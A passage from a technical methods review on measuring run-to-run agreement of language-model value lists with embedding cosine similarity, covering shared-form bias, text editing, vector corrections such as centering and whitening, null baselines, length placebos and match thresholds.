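| 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.85 |

The taxonomy system repeats its labels almost word for word, so its overlap doesn't change with the threshold. Claude Fable 5's overlap falls by about two-thirds when the threshold rises from 0.76 to 0.90, so most of its matches at 0.76 have cosines below 0.90. These could be paraphrases of one theme or false matches between related themes, and changing the threshold doesn't show which. The taxonomy system is more stable at every threshold, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single figure for Claude Fable 5.

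*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) reports theme similarity across 15 pairs of runs alongside Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Adding kappa is sensible, but calculating it requires first deciding whether a theme in one run also appears in another. If that decision relies on inflated cosines, kappa will count false matches as agreement.

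More runs won't remove this bias either. Fifteen pairs come from only six runs, and each run appears in five of them, so the pairs aren't 15 independent measurements. Bagal and colleagues allow for this by leaving out or resampling whole runs when they estimate uncertainty. That accounts for how much the score varies between runs, but if false matches raise every score, the whole uncertainty range will be too high.

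## Removing shared form from the text and from the vectors

If shared form causes false matches, a researcher can try to remove it by editing the statements before embedding them or by adjusting the vectors afterwards.

Editing the text should come before correcting the vectors because anyone can read an edited statement and judge whether it still names the same value, which nobody can do with an adjusted vector. Vector corrections also assume that form and content lie in separate directions, but encoders separate them only partly.

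No published study appears to have tested either approach on value lists. The evidence comes from short stories, Reddit comments, criteria for moral analysis, and collections of sentence pairs.

### Editing the statements

A sensible order is:

1. Split each list into separate statements. Numbers, commas and line breaks show where each one starts, so they have to stay until this step is finished.
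2. Delete numbering, bullets, bold marks and other markup.
3. Cut stock openings and restatements of the situation.
4. Put every statement in one grammatical form, such as a phrase that begins with an "-ing" verb.
5. Bring the statements to a similar length.

Simple pattern-matching rules can handle the first three steps, and a researcher can apply the same rules to every run. The last two steps often need a language model to rewrite the statements, which is riskier. A model might turn both "candor" and "truthfulness" into "honesty", which would make them match before they are compared. An elicitation prompt that asks for short labels avoids most of this rewriting. If rewriting is necessary, the researcher should give the model one statement at a time, without identifying the run it came from.

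The name experiments by Manchanda and Shivaswamy give some evidence that deleting shared words helps. They wrote 50 sets of three paragraphs: an original, a rewording with different names, and a paragraph with the original names but a different meaning. They measured how often an encoder gave a same-meaning pair a higher cosine than a different-meaning pair. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Encoder | Names as written | Same names in all three paragraphs | Names deleted |
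|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 23% | 86% | 93% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 11% | 98% | 98% |

Deleting words worked even when it broke the grammar. One edited paragraph began "and are two mighty rivers", but its cosine similarity with the matching paragraph still rose from 0.54 to 0.70 under a search encoder.

These paragraphs were designed to mislead encoders, so the gains are larger than a researcher should usually expect. On 608 ordinary sentence pairs that contained names, mpnet improved only from 79 to 80 percent on the same measure. In a third test, Manchanda and Shivaswamy compared cosines with people's ratings of machine-written summaries, and deleting names improved the rank correlation for 17 of 19 encoders and worsened it for two. Value statements with a long shared frame may resemble the designed paragraphs, so deletion may help more with them than with bare labels, which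 have little to delete.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy also caution against deleting names when identity matters. It often does in value lists, because "respect for Anna's wishes" and "respect for her sister's wishes" may support opposite choices. Replacing names with roles, such as "the patient" and "the employer", would keep the people distinct.

### A published rule for moral criteria

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* contains the closest published example of such editing. Its human-written and model-written criteria begin with different wording, and the paper notes that cosine similarity is sensitive to such differences.

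Its rule removes the opening verb and any adverbs before it, then puts "Does the response consider" in front of what remains. "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected" becomes "Does the response consider the stakeholders affected". Everything else stays, including negations such as "not" and "avoid" and modal words such as "should" and "may".

The paper doesn't report a comparison of results with and without the rule, so it's unclear how much the rule changed the cosines or whether it improved the matches. A useful test would embed three versions of the same criteria: the originals, those without their openings, and those with the new prefix. The second version would show whether the prefix is needed.

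The prefix makes the two sources more comparable by removing differences such as one author's preference for "acknowledges" over "recognises". But it also gives every criterion the same four words, which add to the shared component and have most influence on short statements. In a word-count comparison, two statements with no words in common would score 0 without the prefix. With it, they would score 0.80 if they were one-word value labels, 4/7 (0.57) if they had three words each, and 0.25 if they were 12-word explanations.

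For this reason, a researcher must choose the match threshold using edited text. Suppose editing raises the shared component from 0.4 to 0.6 (these figures are invented). By the earlier formula, a pair needs a content cosine of 0.50 to reach a threshold of 0.70 before the edit, but only 0.25 after it. The threshold would have to rise to 0.80 to be equally strict. If editing removed more shared wording than it added, the threshold would have to fall.

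*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* applies its threshold of 0.70 to edited text but gives no calibration for it. The paper also provides some evidence that a plain threshold is unreliable even after editing. A language model accepted 5,181 pairs of criteria as matched or nearly matched, but about a third of them (1,723) had a cosine below 0.70 after the edit. Some of these pairs differ in scope, so not all are exact matches that the threshold would have missed.

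The rule also conflicts with itself on one model-written criterion in the paper, which begins "Avoids advocating for systematic deception". The rule removes opening verbs but keeps negations, and "Avoids" is both. Removing it would produce "Does the response consider advocating for systematic deception", which reverses the meaning. The paper doesn't explain which instruction takes priority.

This reversal would do limited harm in that study's matching step, because a language model then reads the full criteria and may pair a positive criterion with a negative one about the same issue. If a value list were matched by cosine similarity alone, no later step would catch the error.

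Deleting adverbs can also change what a criterion requires. One human criterion is that the response "honestly assesses" whether a dormitory room suits a large dog. The rule deletes "honestly", although the paper later gives that word as an example of what makes human criteria harder to satisfy. Deleting it is reasonable for finding criteria on the same subject, but not for deciding whether they have the same requirements.

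### Keeping negations and interests

The next table uses invented statements about a patient whose test has revealed an inherited disease. The careful edits remove the number and the stock opening and put each statement in the same form. The last column shows the statements after too much editing.

| Original statement | Careful edit | Too much removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In this situation, it is important to tell the patient the truth. | telling the patient the truth | telling the truth |
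| 2. In this situation, it is important to avoid telling the employer the result. | not telling the employer the result | telling the employer the result |
| 3. In this situation, it is important to protect the relatives' interest in knowing their risk. | protecting the relatives' interest in knowing their risk | protecting an interest in knowing a risk |

The first statement loses little. The second now recommends the disclosure it originally opposed. The third no longer identifies whose interest is at stake, so the interest could equally be that of the patient, who may not want the relatives to know.

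Careful editing only lowers the word-count cosine between the first two statements from 0.76 to 0.67. They still share "telling" and two uses of "the", partly because the edit gave them the same grammatical form. Any edit that leaves readable phrases will also leave some shared form.

Keeping the negation isn't enough to tell opposite statements apart either. "Not telling the employer the result" and "telling the employer the result" have a word-count cosine of 0.94, and the earlier experiments showed that encoders often score negated sentences as very similar to the originals. A safer approach is to record each statement's direction separately, much as Sorensen and colleagues tagged each value as supporting or opposing an action, and to match two statements only if their directions agree.

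### An encoder trained to ignore grammar

A researcher could use an encoder that captures less of a sentence's grammar instead of rewriting every statement. *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models* (Huang, Huang and Chang, 2021) introduces one called ParaBART, trained on about a million pairs of paraphrases. During training, the model was given one sentence and an outline of its paraphrase's grammar, and had to produce the paraphrase. Because the outline supplied the grammar, the sentence's embedding needed to supply only the meaning. A second network was trained to predict the original sentence's grammar from the embedding, and the encoder was trained to make that prediction harder.

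ParaBART's training reduced the grammatical information in its embeddings without eliminating it. A classifier identified a sentence's top-level structure 80 percent of the time from ordinary BART embeddings and 67 percent of the time from ParaBART's.

When tested on detecting paraphrases among pairs of questions from Quora, ParaBART was right 76.5 percent of the time if the paraphrases had the same top-level structure and 72.7 percent if the structures differed. The Universal Sentence Encoder's accuracy fell much further, from 80.7 to 72.4 percent. ParaBART was therefore less sensitive to grammar, but hardly more accurate when the structures differed. It also does not reduce similarity caused by repeated words or a shared topic.

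### Five corrections to the vectors

The table lists the main corrections that researchers can make after embedding. Here x is a statement's embedding, rescaled to length 1.

| Correction | Formula | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | x − m, where m is the mean embedding of some reference set | The shared part is the same in every statement, and the values in the reference set average out |
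| Removing leading directions | x − (x · v₁)v₁ − … − (x · vₖ)vₖ, where v₁ to vₖ are the k strongest directions in the set, each of length 1 | The strongest directions carry form, not values |
| Whitening | C^(−1/2) (x − m), where C is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together | Every direction should count equally, and the sample is large enough to estimate C |
| Subtracting an empty template | x − e, where e is the embedding of the template with no value in it | The template adds the same vector whichever value fills it |
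| Length strata | (H₁ + … + Hₛ)/s, where each H is the mean cosine among statements in one of s length groups | Differences in length within a group are too small to matter |

In the simplified model from earlier, centering removes the common direction completely. Each embedding is √a · c + √(1 − a) · p, where c is the common direction and p is the content. If the content vectors in the reference set average to zero, the mean embedding is √a · c. Subtracting it leaves √(1 − a) · p. Renormalization, which rescales the result to length 1, then gives p, so the cosine between two embeddings depends only on their content.

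Renormalization is easy to overlook because calculating a cosine already includes it, so anyone who takes cosines between centered embeddings has renormalized them.

### Choosing the statements for the mean

The result of centering depends heavily on which statements are used to compute the mean. If the mean is taken over the two lists being compared, it also contains the values the lists share, and centering subtracts part of those values.

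Suppose two differently worded statements of honesty have a content cosine of 0.80, and honesty makes up a share q of all the statements in the mean. If the set is large and its other values are varied, the cosine after centering is approximately

0.8(1 − q)² / (0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2)

| Honesty's share of the statements in the mean | Cosine between the two honesty statements after centering |
|---|---|
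| close to 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 |

If every run lists five values and always includes honesty, honesty's share of the listed values is 0.2 and the loss from centering is modest. But some prompts, such as Chen and colleagues', ask for only one dominant value. If a model answers "honesty" in 80 percent of runs, centering on those runs would make honesty look unstable even though it is the model's most stable value.

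A better reference set consists of statements the same model generates about other situations, such as fishing quotas, broken promises and organ donation, using the same prompt template and output format. Their mean vector retains the effects of the boilerplate and the encoder's general biases, while values specific to one situation largely average out.

Centering also weakens any value that the model names in almost every situation, because that value is part of the mean. It does not remove similarity that comes from the topic of the dilemma under study, because the mean does not contain that topic, so two different values will still appear more similar if both concern the patient.

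Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used a similar principle to remove grammar from the vectors that the language model DeepSeek-V3 computes internally for sentences of six to ten words. They grouped about 2,000 sentences by their sequence of word classes, such as pronoun, verb, article and noun. Sentences in a group shared a pattern but had different meanings, so the average of their vectors kept the pattern and lost most of the meaning.

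They then subtracted that average from other sentences with the same pattern. The average included none of the sentences they were altering, so the procedure did not subtract a sentence's own meaning or that of its neighbors.

When Acevedo and colleagues removed the average of a sentence pattern from the vectors, a classifier's accuracy at recognizing that pattern fell from 85 to 10 percent. Removing the average of an unrelated pattern lowered accuracy only to 81 percent, so the correction was fairly specific.

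After the correction, the right paraphrase was among a sentence's three closest candidates 90 percent of the time, up from 85 percent. But the correction also removed some shared meaning, according to a broader measure of whether sentences and their paraphrases have the same neighbors. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that a sentence's structure carries part of its meaning because it indicates who does what.

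Their sentences were about as long as short value statements, but the vectors came from inside a language model, not from a sentence encoder. The experiment supports taking the average from separate texts, but it can't show how much the correction would help with value lists.

### Subtracting an empty template

If every statement begins "This action upholds the value of", embedding those words alone and subtracting the result from each statement's vector won't remove the template's effect exactly. An encoder adjusts each word's vector to its neighbors, so the template's contribution varies between statements. Subtraction can also remove more than that contribution.

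Suppose the template's embedding e has length 1, and two statements with unrelated content each have a share a of their squared length in its direction. Their cosine starts at a. Subtracting e from both gives a cosine of

(1 − √a) / 2

When the template's share is 0.6, subtracting e lowers the cosine between unrelated statements from 0.60 to 0.11. When the share is 0.04, subtraction raises the cosine from 0.04 to 0.40, because it leaves a large negative copy of e in both statements' vectors. In this model, subtraction makes unrelated statements look more alike whenever the template's share is below one-quarter.

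Acevedo and colleagues found this problem when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from the vectors of English sentences and their paraphrases. In the model's early layers, where the English vectors had little in common with the Spanish one, the subtraction created strong similarity between each sentence and its paraphrase.

Their solution is to remove only as much of the vector as each sentence contains:

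x − ((x · e)/(e · e)) e

This is called removing the projection. In the model above, it gives unrelated statements a cosine of 0 whatever the template's share. It also removes any meaning that lies in the same direction, and the words "upholds the value of" may well point toward moral content. Averaging the embeddings of the template filled with many unrelated words might give a better estimate of e than embedding the empty template, since a sentence fragment may not behave like a complete sentence.

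### Leading directions and whitening

Removing the strongest directions from the vectors can work if they contain only form, but a strong direction can also carry content. Under DeBERTa, one direction produced nearly all the similarity between Reddit comments, so it is an obvious candidate for removal.

Liu and Shu analyzed comments week by week, using mpnet embeddings with the overall mean subtracted. They treated the leading direction in each week's comments as a measure of the shared news agenda. How strongly the comments followed that direction explained 78 percent of the weekly variation in similarity on the liberal forum and 44 percent on the conservative one. In weeks with major political events, similarity rose because more people were discussing the same subject.

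Something similar could happen with value statements about one dilemma. If most of them concern honesty or loyalty, the leading direction may separate those two values, and removing it would erase the distinction the researcher wants to measure. As with centering, estimating the directions from statements about other situations would be safer.

Whitening keeps every direction, but stretches those in which the embeddings vary little and shrinks those in which they vary a lot, until the variation is equal in all of them. A direction that dominates the raw cosine because of a shared writing habit then counts no more than any other, but random variation in the stretched directions counts more than before.

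*WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening improved general-purpose encoders that had not been trained for sentence similarity. BERT's average score across seven collections of sentence pairs rose from 63.0 to 67.8. On one of the seven, SICK, its score fell from 63.8 to 60.4, and the scores of two other encoders also fell.

Whitening also needs a lot of data. An mpnet embedding has 768 coordinates, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer statements than that has directions with no variation, which the formula can't rescale. A few value lists contain far too few statements, so a researcher would need a large reference set or a simplified version of the method. Liu and Shu suggest that whitening might work better than their own corrections, but they did not test it.

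### Centering and text length

Centering doesn't reliably remove the effect of length. In the truncation test, centered DeBERTa vectors still gave very short and very long comments much higher similarity than those in between.

A mean taken from texts of mixed length can produce this U-shaped pattern. The mean is closest to texts of medium length, so short texts all differ from it in one way and long texts in another. Subtracting the mean leaves those shared differences in place.

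If a researcher pooled value labels with full explanations before centering, the centered labels could share a direction that points away from the explanations. Different labels would then look more alike, and a label would look less like an explanation of the same value. Centering the two formats separately would reduce the problem.

Liu and Shu compared several corrections on a question from Liu's earlier study, which was whether conservative comments became more alike after December 2022 relative to liberal ones. Changes in comment length alone could produce most of the apparent effect, so a good correction should bring the estimate close to zero. The table gives their DeBERTa estimates in standard deviations of each monthly series. The two columns differ only in when the data start.

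| Treatment of the vectors | Data from 2019 | Data from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 0.53 |
| Centered and renormalized | 8.87 | −0.77 |
| Centered and renormalized, within three length groups | 3.05 | −0.41 |
| Leading direction removed, not renormalized | 15.1 | −2.3 |
| Not centered, within five length groups | 1.09 | 0.67 |

Centering raised the estimate for the longer period, but the result was imprecise. After centering, the directions that contributed most to similarity still closely tracked comment length. Removing the leading direction gave even less stable estimates, large and positive in one column and negative in the other. Under mpnet, the length signal was strongest in the sixth to twentieth directions, so removing only the first few would miss most of it.

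Comparing texts within length groups worked best. Liu and Shu sorted comments into five groups, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They calculated the mean cosine within each group and weighted the five means equally. Neither estimate in the last row was statistically significant, and the corresponding estimates under BGE and mpnet were also small. Liu and Shu acknowledge that they chose this correction after seeing the problem, so it needs testing on other data.

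Value statements would need different length boundaries, perhaps separating single words, short phrases, sentences and longer explanations. Each group would need its own match threshold. Statements in different groups are not compared, so the researcher has to edit a label and a sentence to a similar length before comparing them.

### How renormalization reversed a real effect

The most serious failure that Liu and Shu found concerns an experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024. People wrote short stories, either alone or after seeing story ideas from an AI system. Doshi and Hauser found that stories by writers who saw one AI idea were 0.56 standard deviations more alike than stories by those who wrote alone.

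Liu and Shu embedded the 293 stories again with their three encoders. They found the same effect with every encoder when they used raw cosines and the original measure, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. They then centered the embeddings on the mean of all the stories and renormalized them. The effect changed sign with every encoder, to −0.39 under BGE, −0.30 under DeBERTa and −0.23 under mpnet, so the AI-assisted stories now seemed more varied than the others.

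The AI-assisted stories contributed two-thirds of the mean and were also closer to it, so subtracting the mean left them with shorter vectors. Those vectors mostly captured what made each story individual, and renormalization stretched them to full length. This removed the information about how close the stories had been to the mean, which had been a sign that they were alike.

Suppose, for example, that two-thirds of the stories are AI-assisted and the two groups' centers are 0.3 apart. Because the overall mean is a weighted average, it lies 0.1 from the AI-assisted group's center and 0.2 from the other group's. The AI-assisted stories are also more tightly grouped.

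| Measure | AI-assisted stories | Unassisted stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance from the group's center | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Mean raw cosine within the group | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Squared length after centering | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Mean cosine after centering and renormalization | 0.04 | 0.10 |

After centering, a story vector's squared length is the group's squared offset from the overall mean plus a part from individual differences. Only the offset is common to the group, so the average cosine is the squared offset divided by the total squared length. This is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or 0.04, for the AI-assisted stories and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36), or 0.10, for the unassisted stories. The unassisted stories are more varied, but they now have the higher average cosine because their center is farther from the overall mean.

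A comparison of two models' value lists could go wrong in the same way. If one model usually gives the values that dominate the pooled data, its statements will lie close to the mean and have short vectors after centering. It could then seem less consistent than a model with unusual values, even if its answers are more consistent. The model that supplies more statements would also influence the mean more.

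Liu and Shu avoided the reversal by measuring each story's distance from the centroid, or average vector, of the other stories in its group:

d² = |x − g|²

Here g is the centroid, calculated without the story so that the story can't pull it toward itself. Subtracting the same mean m from both vectors doesn't change their difference, because (x − m) − (g − m) = x − g. Without renormalization, a short remainder stays short and correctly counts as a small distance. This measure recovered the original effect, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

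The AI-assisted stories were also 10 to 17 percent longer, which could have contributed to the result. With length controlled, the DeBERTa estimate was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06). The effect was in the same direction, but the evidence under that encoder was weaker.

Centroid distance is useful for comparing how much different models' statements vary, but it doesn't show whether two individual statements name the same value. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two statements is 2 − 2 × their cosine. A cosine threshold of 0.70 is therefore the same as a squared-distance threshold of 0.60, so switching from cosine to distance would leave every false match in place.

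A related measure can compare two prompts. Liu and Shu used it to measure how far apart the left-wing and right-wing comments were:

D = h₁₁ + h₂₂ − 2h₁₂

The first two terms are the mean cosines within each group, and the third is the mean cosine between groups. If shared form adds the same amount to all three, it cancels out. But if each prompt has its own template, shared form raises the first two terms more than the third, and the prompts will seem to produce different values even when they don't, so the researcher would still need to remove the templates from the text first.

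## Baselines and independent checks of agreement

Editing statements and adjusting vectors leave some shared form behind, and it is hard to tell how much. A researcher can test an agreement measure by running it on comparisons with a known answer. A sound measure gives low scores to lists that name different values and high scores to lists that name the same values in different words. As another check, a person or a language model can read the statements and decide which ones match.

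No published study appears to have run all these checks on value lists. The measured results below come from Reddit comments, model responses, interviews and criteria for moral analysis. The examples with value lists use invented numbers.

### Comparisons with a known answer

Suppose one run about a patient's worrying test result lists "protect the patient's privacy". The table compares it with four invented texts.

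| Comparison | Other text | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| Same template, different situation | protect the river's fish | template |
| Same situation, different value | tell the patient the truth | template and topic |
| Equal length, unrelated source | rain fell all weekend | length |
| Same value, reworded | keeping medical results confidential | value and topic |

The reworded pair is a positive control and should score high. The other pairs are null baselines because they name different values. If pairs from different situations average 0.35 and pairs with different values from the same situation average 0.55, the shared topic adds roughly 0.20 to the score.

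The template baseline is the easiest to build. A researcher pairs each list of values with one that the same prompt produced for another situation, much as Kilov and colleagues did with unrelated cases. But a model may list honesty for both a lie to a friend and a medical dilemma, so some matches reflect a shared value rather than the template. Unless the researcher removes these matches, the baseline will be too high.

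For run-to-run agreement, the more relevant baseline compares different values from the same situation, because the runs also share a situation. Someone has to identify the values in one run that have no true match in the other. The baseline is the share of these values that the measure matches anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used the same principle when it compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt.

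A length baseline replaces each statement with a text of equal length. If the replacements come from the same elicitation prompt, they also share its template, and the score will reflect both length and template. To isolate length, the researcher should draw the replacements from texts written under many different prompts.

### Positive controls

A measure that never matched anything would score perfectly on every null baseline. To rule this out, a researcher can have one person reword each value statement, changing its words, sentence pattern and length, and have another person confirm that the value is the same. The share of reworded statements that the measure matches to their originals shows how much real agreement it can detect.

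A graded control is more informative. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of how varied a collection is. They built sequences of five collections, each with 10,000 items. Each sequence changed only the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how different the categories were from one another. They then checked whether each measure moved in the right direction.

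Su and colleagues tested the measures on simulated vectors and Wikipedia text, and the measures performed worse on the Wikipedia text. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used of these measures, averages the distances over all pairs of embeddings. It did worse than several alternatives on all three aspects, and graph entropy did best overall. These measures describe the variety within one collection, so the ranking may not apply to agreement between two lists.

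The method does transfer. A researcher could build pairs of ten-value lists that share zero, two, four, six, eight or all ten values, with every shared value reworded. The agreement score should rise at each step. If it is already 0.90 when the lists share no values, it has little room to rise when they really agree.

### The length placebo

Liu and Shu published the most complete null baseline for length and applied it to the Reddit comparison described earlier. In their sample, the conservative and liberal groups' changes in mean cosine after December 2022 differed by 0.0089 with DeBERTa embeddings (p = 0.021).

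Liu and Shu sorted comments into narrow ranges of word count, with the upper limit of each range about 1.4 times the lower. For each group and month, they replaced every comment with a random one from the same range, drawn from all groups and months. The replacements were similar in length to the originals but had no link to their topics, authors, ideology or dates. Liu and Shu then reran the whole analysis, and repeated the replacement and analysis 50 times. This took little compute because it reused existing embeddings.

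| Texts analyzed | Difference between groups | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.0089 | 100% |
| Random comments of equal length | 0.0072 | 81% |
| One pool of comments, cut to the original lengths | 0.0069 | 78% |

The placebo result was significant at the 5 percent level in 29 of the 50 repetitions, even though the replacement comments were unrelated to the groups or dates they stood for.

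The average conservative comment shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed at about that length. Shorter comments have lower cosine similarity under DeBERTa, so measured similarity fell and then levelled off. The original analysis fitted a straight line to the period before December 2022 and extended it. The extended line kept falling, so the flat similarity scores that followed looked like a rise.

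The placebo doesn't fully separate length from content, since people may write about different things in short comments than in long ones. Liu and Shu addressed this with a simulation, shown in the last row of the table. They used the same pool of 8,000 comments, each at least 200 words long, for every group and month, and cut the comments to match the lengths observed in each. The simulation reproduced 96 percent of the observed difference under BGE and essentially all of the much smaller difference under mpnet.

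When Liu and Shu removed the variation that the placebo predicted, the remaining DeBERTa difference was 0.59 standard deviations (p = 0.48). Comparing comments within length groups, as described earlier, also left no significant difference. There is no longer good evidence of a difference, though neither result proves that the true difference is zero.

On Stack Exchange, the same kind of false result came from answers getting longer. After ChatGPT's release, raw similarity rose by 1.62 standard deviations on Super User and 1.63 on Unix & Linux, but the length placebo rose by more, 1.90 and 2.09 respectively.

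The simulation also showed that the significance test was faulty. Even when neither group's comment lengths changed, 10 to 15 percent of simulated runs produced a significant effect at the 5 percent level. Running a null baseline through the whole analysis, rather than only calculating its average cosine, can reveal such problems.

A researcher who finds that one model's value lists are more consistent than another's could replace every statement with an unrelated text of the same length and recalculate the difference. If most of the difference remains, length is a likely explanation. The 81 percent figure can't be used as a correction because it depends on the encoder and on how comment lengths changed in those two forums.

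### Correcting for false matches

Once the null is known, a researcher can estimate how much agreement is real. Let r be the share of values that truly recur. Suppose that every recurring value finds a match, and that a value with no true partner gets a false match at the null rate. Then

observed = r + (1 − r) · null

and solving for r gives

r = (observed − null) / (1 − null)

The result is 0 when observed agreement equals the null and 1 when every value has a match. Cohen's kappa has the same form and uses the agreement expected by chance as the null.

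The next table applies the formula to the earlier ten-value example, in which four values truly recur. The columns use the two rates at which a pair of different values passes the threshold.

| | Pass rate 0.05 | Pass rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Null | 0.40 | 0.893 |
| Observed agreement | 0.64 | 0.936 |
| Corrected agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Corrected agreement if the observed score is off by 0.02 | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.59 |

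The formula recovers the true figure in both cases, but it also divides any error in the observed score by 1 − null. At the higher pass rate, 1 − null is 0.107, so an error of 0.02 in the observed score moves the result by about 0.19. An error of 0.02 in the null can put the result anywhere from 0.26 to 0.50.

Correction therefore can't fix a saturated measure, one that matches nearly everything. More data would help in principle, but if values were independent, reaching the same precision at the higher pass rate would take about eight times as many values, even if the null were known exactly. A stricter match threshold is usually a better remedy.

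The corrected agreement also depends on the choice of null. If the true null in the first column is 0.40 but the researcher uses a template baseline of 0.20, which leaves out the shared topic, the corrected agreement is 0.55 instead of 0.40.

The formula also assumes that no recurring value goes unmatched, and a positive control can test this. If t is the share of recurring values that find a match, the correction becomes

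r = (observed − null) / (t − null)

Suppose the null is 0.40, t is 0.90, and 40 percent of values recur. Observed agreement is then 0.60. The simpler formula estimates the recurrence rate as 0.33, while this one gives the correct 0.40.

### A normalized score

Qiu and colleagues used a related formula to compare 18 language models. They took at least 30 responses from each model to each of 279 prompts and calculated

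N = (random − between) / (random − within)

Each term is an average distance, which for embeddings is 1 minus the cosine similarity. "Within" covers pairs of responses from one model to the same prompt, "between" covers pairs from different models to the same prompt, and "random" covers 10,000 pairs drawn from all prompts and models. N is 1 if responses from different models are as close as responses from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

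For embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within models, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so N is 0.719/0.794, or about 0.905. BLEU, which compares word sequences, gave only 0.341 on the same responses. The models seemed much more alike in topic and general meaning than in wording.

The score uses random pairs as its zero point, but these usually answer different prompts, so it has the same weakness as the original Hivemind baseline. As a rough illustration, if different ideas under one prompt have a cosine of 0.70, using their distance of 0.30 in place of 0.895 lowers N to 0.62. This shows how much the zero point matters, but it isn't a corrected result, because the 0.70 comes from another encoder and other prompts.

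N also uses one model's variation as the standard for perfect similarity. If the models became more repetitive, the within-model distance would shrink and N would fall, even if different models' responses stayed as far apart as before.

A researcher could use the same formula to compare two elicitation prompts, where "within" refers to runs of one prompt and "between" to runs of different prompts. This would account for ordinary variation from run to run, but different templates would still bias the result, as they do in the other comparisons described earlier. Qiu and colleagues reduced a similar problem by removing explicit style and formatting instructions from their prompts.

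### Choosing a match threshold

To set a threshold, a researcher needs pairs of statements that people have labelled as expressing the same value or different values. The labelling procedure suggested earlier for measuring the same-prompt floor can supply these pairs if the statements have the same format as those in the main study. The researcher then counts how many pairs of each type would pass each possible threshold.

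In the constructed example below, each list has ten values, four of which truly recur, and the pairs are independent. The last column shows agreement under the best-match rule.

| Threshold | Same-value pairs that pass | Different-value pairs that pass | Null for ten candidates | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 85% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.31 |

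True agreement is 0.40 in every row. A threshold of 0.60 finds nearly all the true matches but also gives most unmatched values a false match. Although a threshold of 0.80 misses 40 percent of true matches, it separates recurring values from the others slightly better than 0.70 does.

With ten candidates, a null of 0.10 requires a pass rate of about 1 percent for different-value pairs. At that rate, two hundred labelled pairs of different values would contain about two false matches, far too few to estimate the rate well. A researcher may need a thousand pairs or more, and should test the threshold on situations not used to choose it.

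The modest results for shared ideas in the Hivemind data suggest that even a well-chosen threshold may separate same-value pairs from different-value pairs poorly. If the scores for the two groups overlap heavily, the researcher needs another method.

### Resampling situations

An agreement score also needs an uncertainty interval. Comparing ten runs on each of 40 situations produces 45 pairs per situation, or 1,800 in total. These pairs aren't independent, because some share a run and all the pairs for one situation share its topic.

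As a hypothetical example, suppose average agreement has a standard deviation of 0.15 between situations, and agreement scores for pairs within a situation have a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating all 1,800 pairs as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.01. Allowing for the differences between situations widens the interval to about ±0.05.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get the wider interval. The researcher draws 40 situations at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs for each one, and recalculates the score. The researcher repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Each repetition should also recalculate the null and the corrected agreement, since they vary with the situations too. For a template baseline, the researcher must not pair a situation drawn twice with its own copy.

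*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that experts and language models identified in interviews, resampling whole interviews to estimate uncertainty. With only 12 interviews, though, even a correct uncertainty interval can't show much about how the results would differ for other people.

Bagal and colleagues resampled runs, which shows how much a score depends on the particular runs. A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about dilemmas in general also needs to know how much the score depends on the choice of dilemmas, and can measure this by resampling situations.

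### Using cosine only to find candidates

A language model can read each pair of statements and decide whether they match, but checking every pair takes a lot of computation, since two lists of 20 values contain 400 pairs. Researchers can therefore use cosine only to shortlist pairs for the model to judge, as in the matching of human and model criteria described earlier.

In that study, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, GPT-5.4 judged the shortlisted pairs with access to the dilemma and both sets of criteria. It was instructed to imagine two assessors grading the same student's answer, each using a different set. Two criteria were "matched" if the same feature of the answer would make both assessors adjust the score in the same way. They were "nearby" if this would usually happen but the criteria differed somewhat in scope.

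The paper counts nearby pairs as confirmed, a rule that suits grading better than it suits value lists. One pair it kept matches a criterion about a friend's resentment with one about weighing short-term hurt feelings against long-term resentment. A student's answer could easily satisfy both, but only the second requires comparing two harms. A study of value lists should report exact matches separately from nearby ones.

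The judge also can't recover a true match that the cosine search missed. Researchers can limit this problem by setting a low threshold for candidates and checking some of the rejected pairs. The paper gave GPT-5.4 both full sets without the cosine results, and counted a consideration as unique to one side only when the judge and the cosine search agreed. This method is cautious, but it will miss some real differences.

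*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) used a stricter rule to merge values from 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed each person about a difficult question, such as what an AI should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when making a choice. The researchers arranged the merged cards in a "moral graph", which records which values people consider wiser in a given context.

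For each new card, the system searched for existing cards with similar embeddings. It embedded only the list of things a person attends to, so a shared title couldn't raise the similarity. A language model then merged two cards only if they met all four written criteria:

- Both cards would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things.
- The person who expressed one value would feel that the other card fully captured it.
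- Both cards had roughly the same level of detail.
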